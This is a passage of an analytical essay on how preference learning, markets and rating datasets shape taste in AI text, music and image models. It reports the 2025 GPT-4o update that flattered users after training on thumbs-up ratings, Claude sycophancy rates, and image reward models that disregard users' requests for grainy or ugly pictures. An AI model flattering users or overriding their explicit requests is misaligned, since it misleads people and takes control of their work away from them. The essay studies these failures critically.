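When two texts are equally good, only p^γ differs between them. Suppose a base model writes the widower's story 60% of the time and the dummy story 40%, and raters would find them equally good if they didn't prefer typical text. With γ = 2, the trained model writes the widower's story 69% of the time, since 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. With γ = 5, it does so 88% of the time. As the penalty weakens further, γ grows and the dummy story almost disappears. In an illustration from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee answers each time that the coffee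 filed a police report because it got mugged.

Raters' taste is probably not the only cause of this narrowing. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the penalty itself makes a model overweight majority opinions. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* followed two small model families through training and measured how surprising their stories were to a model from the other family. Nearly all of the drop came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on ranked pairs. Stories from one family, Zephyr, were 24.9% less surprising after the imitation stage and 24.0% less surprising after the ranked pairs. Whoever chose the examples may also have had conventional taste, but training had not yet used any votes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports, however,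 that imitation produces too much variety with some combinations of model and data.

Zhang and colleagues suggest asking a model for five jokes with the probability of each, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as an ordinary request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on different tasks and reports that it did about as well as simply asking for many answers, or worse. With either method, the user has to know to ask for several answers, and a user who asks for one joke gets the typical one.

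### Painting by poll

Crowds can also narrow what people get because somebody has to combine votes that disagree. In 1994 the Russian-born artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid hired a market-research firm to poll Americans about what they wanted in a picture, as the University Art Museum recounts, and then combined the answers into two paintings, *America's Most Wanted* and *America's Most Unwanted*. The wanted picture is about the size of a dishwasher, the size respondents preferred, and shows a lakeside landscape with deer and George Washington. Melamid told The Nation (1994) that the pair wanted to understand the wishes of the American people. One gallery visitor thought the result looked like something from Kmart, according to The Attic's *Art by Popular Demand*.

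But the poll asked about features such as size, colour and subject, and the artists combined the popular answers, so nobody had voted for the picture itself. Someone who likes landscapes and someone who likes historical figures may both dislike a landscape with a president in it.

Komar and Melamid had expected Americans to have diverse tastes, and they told a correspondent on the Dia Center for the Arts website that the poll contradicted this. But people who agree about the features they like in a painting may still disagree about particular pictures. *USA's Most Wanted*, the Center's summary of the poll, reports that regular museum visitors were less likely to state a firm preference for one type of painting and more likely to say that their opinion of a work depended on several things. That answer is hard to turn into an instruction for a painter.

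### The draft that is nobody's favourite

Preference learning asks people about whole drafts, but it can still settle on one that nobody likes best. Suppose a company has three versions of the neighbour story: a lush one full of description, a spare one with very little, and a compromise. Half the raters would score the lush draft 3 and the spare draft 0, the other half would do the reverse, and everyone would score the compromise 2. Suppose each rater's choices also follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so that she usually picks the draft she scores higher, but less consistently when the scores are close.

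A rater who loves lush prose picks the compromise over the lush draft 27% of the time (1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.27), while one who loves spare prose does so 88% of the time (1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88). Across all raters, the compromise therefore beats the lush draft about 57.5% of the time, and it beats the spare draft equally often. The lush and spare drafts each win half the votes against each other. A reward model that fits these votes scores the compromise about 0.30 above each rival, so a developer who always sends the highest-scoring draft will send everyone the compromise.

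The compromise leads only because raters sometimes choose the draft they scored lower. If they always chose the one they scored higher, all three drafts would tie. Raters do this more often when the two scores are close, so their votes carry some information about how strongly they feel.

If the company could send only one story, the compromise would be the right choice on these numbers, because everyone would get a 2, whereas either of the other drafts would average 1.5. A magazine is in roughly that position, but a language model can write a different story for each reader. If it sent people their own favourites, everyone would get a 3. The image company Krea has refused to average people's tastes for a similar reason.

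*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people with different tastes vote into one pool, the scores fitted to their votes rank the options by Borda count. Here, a draft's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the other drafts. The proof assumes unlimited votes and that people compare every pair equally often.

Fitting the formula adjusts each draft's score until the formula predicts as many wins for that draft as it actually had. A draft with more total wins therefore gets a higher score, whichever drafts it beat.

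Borda count can pass over a draft that beats every rival head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank the lush draft first, the compromise second and the spare draft last. The other 40 rank the compromise first, the spare draft second and the lush draft last. This time, everyone votes exactly as they rank. The table gives the share of votes each draft wins.

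| | Against lush | Against compromise | Against spare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lush | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Compromise | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Spare | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer the lush draft to both others, but the compromise gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the spare draft. If the company had left out the spare draft, the lush one would have won. Whoever decides which drafts people compare can therefore affect the result, even when everyone votes honestly.

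Raters may also vote dishonestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that they can gain by misreporting what they like. If 21 of the lush draft's 60 supporters pretended to prefer the spare draft to the compromise, the compromise's average would fall to 59.5% and the lush draft would win. Hired raters have little reason to do this, but fans of a particular style might on a public voting site.

Pooling votes can also fail a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns mostly from well-off users. Those users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions them less. This saves most students a little time but may cost the poorest a lot of money. Readers who love an unpopular form of fiction have less at stake, but a model could likewise stop producing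 that form by default. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help these readers, though it would also favour people with extreme tastes.

### When pooling does no harm

Pooling is harmless when people have similar tastes and differ only through random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled scores then rank the options in the same order as people's average ratings, provided that the errors are independent and follow the same pattern for every option. Suppose every rater would score the lush draft 3, the compromise 2 and the spare draft 0 when attentive, but some are tired or distracted. With enough votes, the lush draft comes first. Similarly, many raters will miss a mistake such as the narrator's flat changing floors, but hardly anyone will like a draft better for it, so the mistake should lower the draft's score in a large vote.

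Lovers of lush and spare prose don't meet this condition. They all give the compromise draft a 2, but their scores for the lush draft lie 1.5 above or below its average. They therefore disagree much more about one draft than the other, and they do so because of taste, not carelessness. A developer who sees only the pooled votes may not be able to tell which is the cause. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average rating from comparisons alone, however many votes people cast.

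As a partial remedy, they built reward models that give each text a range of scores instead of a single one. They tried these on chatbot answers that some raters had compared for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone, and for 77% with the harmlessness comparisons alone. When they mixed the two sets without labels, the share fell to 53%, a sign that the combined data contained more than one standard. A developer could look for stories that divide readers in the same way. A wide range of scores wouldn't show whether those readers have different tastes or were careless. The developer could find out by asking the same people about the same stories again, as Hodgson did with the wine judges.

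## Does popularity or sales show that a work is good?

Defenders of the market think that what people buy reveals more about taste than votes or survey answers do. A reader who buys a book of stories gives up money for it, and if she enjoys the book she may buy the author's next one. A paid rater can choose between two stories without caring much about either, and she never has to read the winner again. Defenders can also argue that the market is legitimate because no committee decides what the reader should like, she spends her own money, and other readers remain free to buy something else.

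Survey answers deserve some suspicion. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, asked people how well they knew several obscure bands, including one the researchers had made up, called Peter on Fire. About 14% said they had heard of it, and another 2% said they knew it pretty well.

### What a purchase reveals

Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference, an idea Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If a reader buys the widower's story when she could have bought the dummy story for the same price, an economist infers that she prefers the widower's story, without asking her why.

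A reader's purchase shows which story she prefers only if several assumptions hold. She has to know the other story exists and be able to get it. She has to be choosing for her own pleasure, since a student may buy a novel only because it is on an exam. Her taste also has to be fairly stable. If she buys the widower's story on Monday and the dummy story on Tuesday at the same prices, neither purchase shows much about which she prefers.

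Even when these assumptions hold, a sale reflects what the buyer expected. She pays for a novel before she reads it, and may choose it because of the cover or a review. Rereading it is better evidence that she likes it, because by then she knows what she is getting.

A purchase also gives some idea of how much a reader wanted a book, because she gave up money for it. This is less true of music now. According to AFP's *Key highlights from IFPI Global Music Report 2026* (2026), streaming brings in nearly 70% of the recording industry's revenue, and there are 837 million paid subscriptions. A subscriber usually pays the same whatever she plays, so she gives up only time to hear another song, and hardly even that if she is doing something else. In a count of plays, someone who leaves a playlist running all day counts for more than someone who listens closely to one album. The market for paintings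 has the opposite problem, because one rich collector can outbid thousands of people who love a picture.

People may also not know what they are choosing. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports on a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer. Of those who stream music, 74% thought that their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. But among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of users had AI tracks without realising it. This is a limit of revealed preference, because playing a song without knowing that a machine made it doesn't show whether the listener minds.

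### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

A defender of the market might still expect the best songs to sell best. This is hard to check with real sales because each song is released only once, so nobody can see whether a hit would succeed again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this by creating several small music markets in an experiment known as Music Lab.

The researchers put 48 songs by unknown bands on a website and recruited 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults. Participants could listen to as many songs as they liked, rate them from one to five stars, and download them for free. A random fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided among eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. Because the worlds had the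 same songs and similar people, any difference in the songs' popularity beyond chance must have come from the visible download counts.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world. In the first version, the songs appeared in a randomly ordered grid with their download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much more obvious.

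The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and approaches 1 when one song has nearly all of them. In both versions, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and the ranked list produced more inequality than the grid. To measure unpredictability, the researchers averaged the differences in a song's share of downloads between each pair of worlds. For example, a song with 2% of the downloads in one world and 6% in another differs by 4 percentage points. The differences between worlds were larger than those between random halves of the independent group, and they were largest with the ranked list. Making popularity more visible therefore made the hits bigger and made it harder to predict which songs would become hits.

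The mix of participants also differed between the two versions (36% were female in the first and 74% in the second), so the ranking may not explain the whole increase. But each version had its own independent group, and showing the counts had the same kind of effect in both.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The measure is rough, because at least half of the participants downloaded nothing, and in the first version of the experiment the independent group's downloads averaged only about 33 per song. More importantly, it is a crowd's standard of quality. The experiment tests whether a market picks the songs that people would have picked by themselves, so a critic who thinks teenagers have poor taste in music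 could accept every result without changing her mind about any song.

The download counts seem to have affected what people tried more than what they liked. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and treated each download as two decisions, one to listen to a song and one to keep it. Other people's choices influenced only the decision to listen. If this is right, a participant's decision to keep a song she has heard is fairly good evidence of her own taste, but the total number of downloads also depends on how many people heard the song.

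### Turning the chart upside down

Salganik and Watts went further in 2008 and falsified the rankings. They let download counts build up in two new worlds, then swapped the count and list position of the most popular song with those of the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on for all 24 pairs. Participants then downloaded the songs that had been moved up more often than their quality warranted, at least at first.

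The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt thinks both studies nevertheless give the market some support. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), he looked at the 20 pairs in which the inversion had promoted the song that an independent group judged worse. In every pair, the worse song's advantage shrank as more people took part. The best song had been at the bottom of a list that people had to scroll through, but among the later half of participants it still got 75 downloads to the worst song's 74 in one world, and 99 to 58 in the other.

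In van de Rijt's explanation, a bad choice stays on top only if each new group picks it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose only 15% of readers would choose story A over story B on their own, but 95% of the first readers happened to choose A. If later readers give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd's choices, 55% of the next group will choose A. If the two groups are the same size, A's share of all choices so far falls to 75%, so 45% of the third group chooses A. A's share keeps falling until B takes the lead. A can keep its lead only if people follow the crowd much more closely than this.

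They usually don't, in the experiments that van de Rijt reviewed. In one, four fake ratings favoured a wine tainted with vinegar over the same wine without it, and only 17% of the real tasters agreed. He also compared the earlier and later halves of the downloads in the original Music Lab worlds. The correlation between a song's rank and its quality rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. When songs were shown in a grid, it averaged about 0.63 in the earlier half and 0.78 in the later half, about as high as it could be with so few downloads. When they were shown in a ranked list, it rose only from about 0.57 to 0.66, although about 0.75 was possible.

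Van de Rijt calls the correction nearly complete, which seems right for the grid but too strong for the ranked list, which looks more like a real chart. Even when songs are ranked in the correct order, the gaps in their popularity can be exaggerated. The best song may deserve first place without deserving ten times as many listeners as the second.

The correction also requires unpopular songs to remain available, as van de Rijt acknowledges. In Music Lab, listeners could reach the lowest-ranked song by scrolling down. But a bookshop sends unsold novels back to the publisher, and *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Deezer has announced it will delete tracks nobody has played for several months. A language model trained on users' choices may stop writing a kind of story altogether, and users can't bring it back by choosing it.

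### Half the uploads and few of the plays

Deezer's figures for AI music show how different measures of a market can suggest opposite conclusions. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. But these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning the plays were faked, typically to collect royalties.

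The number of uploads shows that AI songs are cheap to make. It is no evidence that anyone wants to hear them.

The share of streams is better evidence about listeners, but Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. As in Music Lab, listeners can't come to like songs they haven't tried. The total also includes streams of decades of older music, which new songs by human musicians have to compete with too. A fairer test would give new AI tracks and new tracks by unknown musicians the same number of recommendations, and compare how often listeners came back to them.

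The fraud figure is a reason to be cautious about any count of plays, since bot streams don't reflect anyone's taste. If the 1–3% includes fake streams and the 85% fraud rate still applied, real people's listening to AI tracks would make up only about 0.15–0.45% of all streams. But 85% is Deezer's upper figure for an earlier year, and Deezer sells its detection technology, so it has some interest in the problem looking serious.

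The playlists of people who switch to Deezer suggest that AI music reaches more listeners than its share of streams implies. In June 2026, 43% of them had at least one AI track, compared with nearly 57% in October (Deezer, 2026). But a single track is enough to count, and it may have ended up there without much choice by the listener. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) describes an AI-generated band whose songs appeared in Discover Weekly, a playlist that Spotify's software compiles for each user. Saving such a song probably means the listener enjoyed it, but a listener may also let it play without noticing it.

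### Who may be number one

Some AI songs have reached the charts. In 2025, "Walk My Walk", by a virtual country singer called Breaking Rust, topped a Billboard chart of country downloads. A song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on that chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). A small group of fans, or one person with some money, could therefore get a song onto the chart.

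An Australian producer's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer", with AI-generated vocals and drums, is a more impressive case. By late August 2026 it had spent 16 weeks in a top-20 chart of Australian singles and had peaked at number two, according to Fortune (2026). A song can't easily stay there that long on curiosity alone. But listeners already knew and loved the tune, so its success is weak evidence that AI can write a hit.

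Chart compilers have responded by restricting which AI recordings can chart. In July 2026, IFPI (2026), which represents the recording industry worldwide, announced principles for official charts in several dozen countries. A recording made with generative AI qualifies only if the AI service was lawful and authorised, the track is "substantially human made", and nobody appears to have manipulated its streams. The Australian industry's association, ARIA (2026), barred wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts, starting at the end of August. It may also remove songs retrospectively and ask for number-one awards back, though artists can contest an exclusion.

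Although the rule against manipulation makes a chart a more accurate measure of what people listen to, the rule against machine-made songs makes it less accurate. If a million Australians played an AI song by choice, the chart would still leave it out. IFPI's chief executive defends the exclusion by saying that charts "do more than just track sales" and celebrate human artistry. That is a reasonable purpose for a chart, and 60% of the people in Deezer's poll agreed that fully AI-generated tracks shouldn't appear in major charts beside human ones. But it is the purpose of a committee that represents record companies that compete with AI music. Anyone who uses such a chart as evidence of popular taste has to allow for the songs it excludes.

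The line is also hard to enforce. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) criticizes the new rules for covering AI recordings but not AI-assisted songwriting. Australia's rules, published five days later, require humans to have written the song and performed its lead vocal and main instruments. But a singer can record lyrics written by a chatbot without disclosing it.

### The thumbs-up button

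A chart only records people's choices, but a company can also train its model on them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained an update with an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and their ratings and usage, compared with those of other users, suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though none explicitly identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI released the update because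 of the users' positive response, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI changed several things at once and said only that user ratings had probably contributed, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings did alone. But ratings could plausibly encourage flattery. Suppose a user pastes in her own draft of the widower's story and gets two replies, one with the comment that it is deeply moving and the other with the comment that the last paragraph explains too much. She may well give the first a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down, even if she would be grateful for the second a month later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

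The episode is weaker evidence for trusting experts over users than it first appears. The testers' doubts were vague, and testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out well. Users liked the model in a short test, but after the release, when far more people were using it, their feedback helped OpenAI see the problem within about two days. This suggests that a company should collect ratings over a longer period before it trusts them.

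AI models have continued to flatter users since that update. In a post that the programmer Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models behaved sycophantically in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These figures don't show that training on user ratings was the cause, since a model could also learn to flatter from hired raters or from the texts it imitates.

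Training AI models on usage also weakens the market's claim to be a legitimate judge. A reader who buys a book decides only for herself, but when she gives a chatbot's response a thumbs-up, she also affects what other users get. OpenAI conceded that no single default could capture all the preferences of ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week at the time.

### Niches and scorned favourites

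Defenders of the market can reply that many different kinds of work can succeed in it at once. If one reader in a thousand loves stories that stop without resolution, those stories have a thousand potential buyers on a site with a million readers. That may be enough to keep an author writing, even though a vote of all million readers would rank the stories near the bottom. The Cowboy Artists of America did well in much the same way, through their own galleries. This is an advantage over pooled votes, which can leave everyone with a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

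Total sales are a poor measure of how good a work is. A thousand sales of a harpsichord record may reflect more enthusiasm than a thousand sales of a pop single, because far fewer people were ever likely to buy it. For a niche work, the share of people who come back for more after trying it is more informative. Niche tastes also get little weight if a company pools all its users' choices into one reward model, where the thousand readers who love unresolved endings become 0.1% of the data.

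Defenders of popularity can also point out that experts have often scorned work that lasted. Hume thought it absurd to rank Bunyan with Addison, and jazz critics dismissed the electric guitar. Judged by later reputation, prize juries have a mixed record too. But the most famous case, the Impressionists, gives little support to popularity as a measure of quality, because they depended on a few buyers such as Durand-Ruel and Caillebotte. The market helped them because one determined buyer could back a painter without persuading a jury or a majority.

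These examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the works that critics scorned and that lasted, and forget the scorned best-sellers that nobody reads now. A fairer test would take all the novels published in one year, pair those that sold equally well but got very different reviews, and count how many in each group still had readers fifty years later. If the well-reviewed novels lasted no better than the others, reviews would have added nothing to sales figures as a way of predicting which novels last.

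## Whose taste is already built into image models?

Developers of image models had billions of web images to sort and couldn't wait fifty years to see which ones would last, so they used the ratings they could get. One of the most influential tools for this was the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores images on how good they look. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded LAION in 2021 as a non-profit to build free datasets and models. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures that had passed the predictor's filter. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced the ratings behind the predictor and tested which images it scores highly.

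### A photography contest and some AI enthusiasts

The predictor learned to score images from 1 to 10 using 428,632 rated examples. About 60% were photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language contest site whose members voted on them between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures that 294 AI enthusiasts made and rated in 2022. Eighteen LAION volunteers rated the remaining 6%, which came from a set meant to teach the predictor about images containing text.

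Each image counted once in training, however many people had rated it. A contest photograph's score was the average of about 210 votes, but most of the other images had a single rating, so one enthusiast's rating of a picture usually had as much influence as some 200 photographers' votes on a photograph. The 50 most active enthusiasts supplied 87.4% of the ratings of AI-generated pictures. If they rated the same mix of pictures as everyone else, these 50 people decided the scores of roughly 30% of the images the predictor learned from.

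Schuhmann explained in a video that he had included each dataset once because this seemed best to his "subjective taste". He apparently saw the predictor as a first attempt. He encouraged others to try larger datasets, and asked for volunteers to redo a step because he had lost the code. But by January 2026, LAION had not released a successor. Becker measures authority by whether other people act on a verdict. By that measure, Schuhmann gained a gatekeeper's power because developers adopted his filter, though he had not claimed to be a judge of art.

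The predictor also lost information that the contest votes contained. DPChallenge members judged how good a photograph was for a set theme, such as skyscapes, so marks from different contests aren't comparable. Photographs on unhappy themes, such as fear, tended to get lower marks, and a program trained on those marks may learn that frightening pictures are worse. The researchers who first collected the votes kept the full spread of marks for each photograph, and found that the photographs that divided voters were often unconventional, for example because they used a technique in a new way.

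The predictor learned only the averages. Suppose half the voters give one photograph a 9 and half give it a 3, while everyone gives another photograph a 6. The predictor receives the same score for both, although half the voters love the first one. Both also fall below 6.5, the score researchers commonly treat as the mark of a high-quality image.

### 208 street scenes and one Picasso

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. Of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets, 208 scored 6.5 or more. Only one of 762 Picassos and none of the 107 Warhols scored that high. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Like Danto's visitor Testadura, who saw only paint, the predictor receives only the image.

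They also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, of which 177 reached 6.5. The table gives the results for some of the museum's departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
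| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of an "imperial gaze" that judges all art by white, western tastes. A simpler explanation fits the table at least as well: the predictor gives flat, realistic pictures higher scores than objects. European sculpture did about as badly as African art, and Greek and Roman art did worst, although western collectors have prized it for centuries. The Asian works that did well were all Japanese woodblock prints, 55 of them by Hokusai and Hiroshige, who are best known for landscapes. Taylor and colleagues accept that the difference between pictures and objects may explain part of the pattern. Comparing Persian with European book illustrations would be a better test of cultural bias.

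The cause of the low scores may not matter much for an image model, though. If developers keep only high-scoring images, the model will train on few African masks, whether they score low because they are African or because they are masks. A preference for realistic pictures is also a taste, and some traditions produce such pictures much more often than others. Taylor and colleagues suggest calling the predictor a measure of photorealism. A low score for Picasso would then be unsurprising and harmless, but it does harm when people use the score as a general measure of quality.

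### How much of it is left?

Outsiders cannot tell how much current models still depend on the predictor, because developers now disclose little about their training data. Stability AI named LAION's datasets as a source for its early models, but described the data for a 2024 model only as varied, filtered and partly synthetic. Other developers have used the predictor to filter their own collections. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the lead researcher of the image company Krea warned that a model trained on another model's pictures can pick up that model's recognisable look. Models whose developers never used the predictor might have inherited some of its taste this way.

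Some developers have replaced the LAION predictor. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, compares several scoring programs with the judgments of people trained in art, design or photography on a test set of 1,000 images. The LAION predictor's rank correlation with these judgments was only 0.29, while Baidu's own program reached 0.74. Baidu's program had an advantage, because the company had collected the program's training data and the test set in much the same way. Baidu had also found that training alone couldn't reliably improve people's sensitivity, so it required its raters to pass a test of aesthetic judgment, and somebody had to decide which answers passed. Many of the raters for the test set came from art schools, and Bourdieu would not have called their taste neutral either.

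### Changing one thing at a time

Taylor and colleagues compared different pictures, so it is hard to tell which feature lowered a picture's score. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) instead changed one feature, skin tone, within the same picture. Xu took photographs of 210 real faces, made three lighter-skinned and three darker-skinned versions of each, and scored all the versions with four programs. With the LAION predictor and with PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, the originals scored at or near the top, and changes in either direction lowered the score.

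Xu then lightened and darkened everything except the skin, and the scores fell by about as much. These two programs seem to penalise any change to the original photograph, whether or not it affects the skin. Xu calls this a preference for fidelity and distinguishes it from a preference for lighter or darker people. The other two programs showed no such clear pattern.

The same test had suggested that the LAION predictor strongly preferred darker skin in AI-generated faces, but on real faces it leaned towards lighter skin, and less than a sixth as strongly. An audit that used only generated faces would have found a bias that came mostly from how the image generator drew them.

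Xu's result is reassuring only about skin lightness, which is not the same as race. Xu describes another 2026 audit, which found that when developers optimised image models for either of two reward models, more than 80% of Black subjects came out looking white. Xu doesn't dispute this, or Taylor and colleagues' findings about gender and culture.

A preference for fidelity also favours some styles over others. The LAION predictor penalised blur about six times as much as altered skin tone, which counts against a photographer who blurs a picture on purpose, but PickScore rewarded strong blur. A developer who switches from one to the other changes the taste built into the model, perhaps without noticing.

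### What a 95% rule removes

Later developers chose their raters more carefully, but this can narrow a model's taste further. According to *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the developers of HPSv3, an image reward model released in 2025, first required raters to match the choices of professional artists 80% of the time. They then trained the model only on pairs of images where they had more than 95% confidence in the raters' agreement. Almost 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40.

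The first rule may be stricter than it sounds. The MFA writers who judged prompted AI writing agreed with one another only about 70% of the time. If artists agree about images no more often than that, a professional artist could fail the test. But the test may have used easier pairs. In that case it would mainly have caught careless raters, which is sensible.

The second rule can remove minority tastes from the training data. Suppose 80% of raters prefer polished photographs, 20% prefer grainy ones, and ten raters compare one of each. If confidence means the share of raters who agree, exceeding 95% requires all ten to agree. All ten will choose the polished photograph 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107) and the grainy one about once in ten million times. Of 1,000 such pairs, about 107 therefore survive, and the polished photograph wins in all of them. From these pairs, the reward model learns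 that polish always wins, even though a fifth of the original votes went to the grainy photographs.

Defenders of the rule can argue that much disagreement comes from carelessness, and that unanimous pairs are the best way to teach a model that a hand has five fingers. But developers also use the score to choose between competent pictures. People disagree more about these, so the rule would have left fewer of them in the training pairs. The contest votes suggest that this puts unconventional pictures at a disadvantage, since unconventional photographs were the ones that divided people.

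### Asking for an ugly picture

People sometimes want a picture to be ugly. A poster about war may need harsh colours, and a photographer may want the grain of old film. Guo and colleagues tested whether image models and reward models respect such requests. They took 300 captions of everyday scenes and had a language model add qualities that a rating guide marks as bad, such as poor lighting. Ten image models each made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered version.

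Seven reward models and text-matching programs then chose which picture better fitted the altered caption. The correct answers came from a large model that can read images, whose answers agreed closely with people's (a kappa of 0.80). HPSv3 was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance, and its predecessor HPSv2.1 was right 57% of the time. CLIP and BLIP, two older programs that match images to text and were not trained on people's preferences, were right 91% and 97% of the time. The altered captions were therefore not too hard to understand, and training on preferences is the likely cause of the failures. However, PickScore was also trained on preferences and was right 85% of the time, about as often as GPT-5, so the problem seems to depend on which preferences developers collect and how they use them.

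Reward models with this bias can pass it on to image models trained on their scores. DanceFlux is a version of the image model Flux, further trained partly on HPSv2.1's scores. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the altered caption showed no more of the requested ugliness than its picture for the plain caption.

Guo and colleagues found a similar bias against negative emotions. They edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, afraid or sad. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 gave the angry picture the higher score only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. DanceFlux could draw happy faces but usually failed with negative emotions.

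They also collected 2,928 photographs from the contest site that deliberately used effects such as blur or grain. For each one, an image model made a clean picture of the same subject from a description that left out the effect. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt given to HPSv3 asked for the effect.

The most quotable result, HPSv3's low score for Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, is weaker evidence. The painting scored 5.23, while polished AI images often score between 10 and 15. Only the differences between such scores have meaning, and if raters compared only pictures made for the same prompt, as is usual, the scores of a Munch and an AI-generated sunset may not be comparable.

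### Overruling the user

Guo and colleagues argue that such models undermine users' autonomy. They regard an image generator as a tool, and think that one that turns a request for a harsh picture into a pleasant one substitutes the developer's judgment for the user's. They also fear what they call reversed alignment, in which users gradually adapt their taste to the model's. Cutting's lecture experiment makes this plausible, since a few glimpses of unfamiliar paintings seemed to change his students' preferences. But Guo and colleagues tested models, not users, so nobody knows how often users' tastes change in this way.

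Guo and colleagues also borrow the idea of value capture from C. Thi Nguyen, the philosopher who compared appreciation to a game. Value capture occurs when someone with a rich and subtle value enters a setting that offers a simplified version of it, often a number, and starts making decisions based on that version instead. A person may start counting her steps to become healthier and end up caring mostly about the count. Guo and colleagues think a single reward score replaces a richer idea of beauty in the same way.

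The comparison to value capture fits developers best, because a team that set out to make good pictures may end up wanting a higher place on a leaderboard. It fits users less well, since most of them never see the score. When a model doesn't follow a user's request, she loses control of her picture, but she may still know exactly what she wanted. This would be value capture only if she came to want whatever scores well.

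There is a good argument for a conventional default style. A prompt like "a dog on a beach" doesn't specify a style, so the model has to use one, and any style reflects somebody's taste. A sharp, pleasant picture will probably satisfy more of the people who type this than a grainy or unsettling one would. Many of them wouldn't know how to describe the lighting they like, whereas an artist who wants grain can ask for it in a few words.

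Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably follow general preferences when the user gives no instructions. They object to disadvantaging people with unusual tastes for the majority's convenience. Their results suggest that developers can avoid this. Google's image model Nano Banana produced conventionally attractive pictures from the plain captions and was the best at changing them on request. The case for following general preferences therefore supports a pleasant default, but not a model that sticks to it after a user has asked for something else. Even a flexible model helps only users who know what to ask for, and someone who has seen only polished pictures may never think to ask for grain.

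### Krea's open partiality

In 2025 Krea worked with Black Forest Labs, the company behind Flux, on FLUX.1 Krea, an image model openly designed to reflect a particular taste. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's method, describes two stages. The model first learns from as many styles as possible, including bad pictures so that it can avoid producing them. Later training narrows its output towards a chosen look, which took fewer than a million carefully selected images. Krea didn't want to mix different people's tastes at this stage because it expected bland results.

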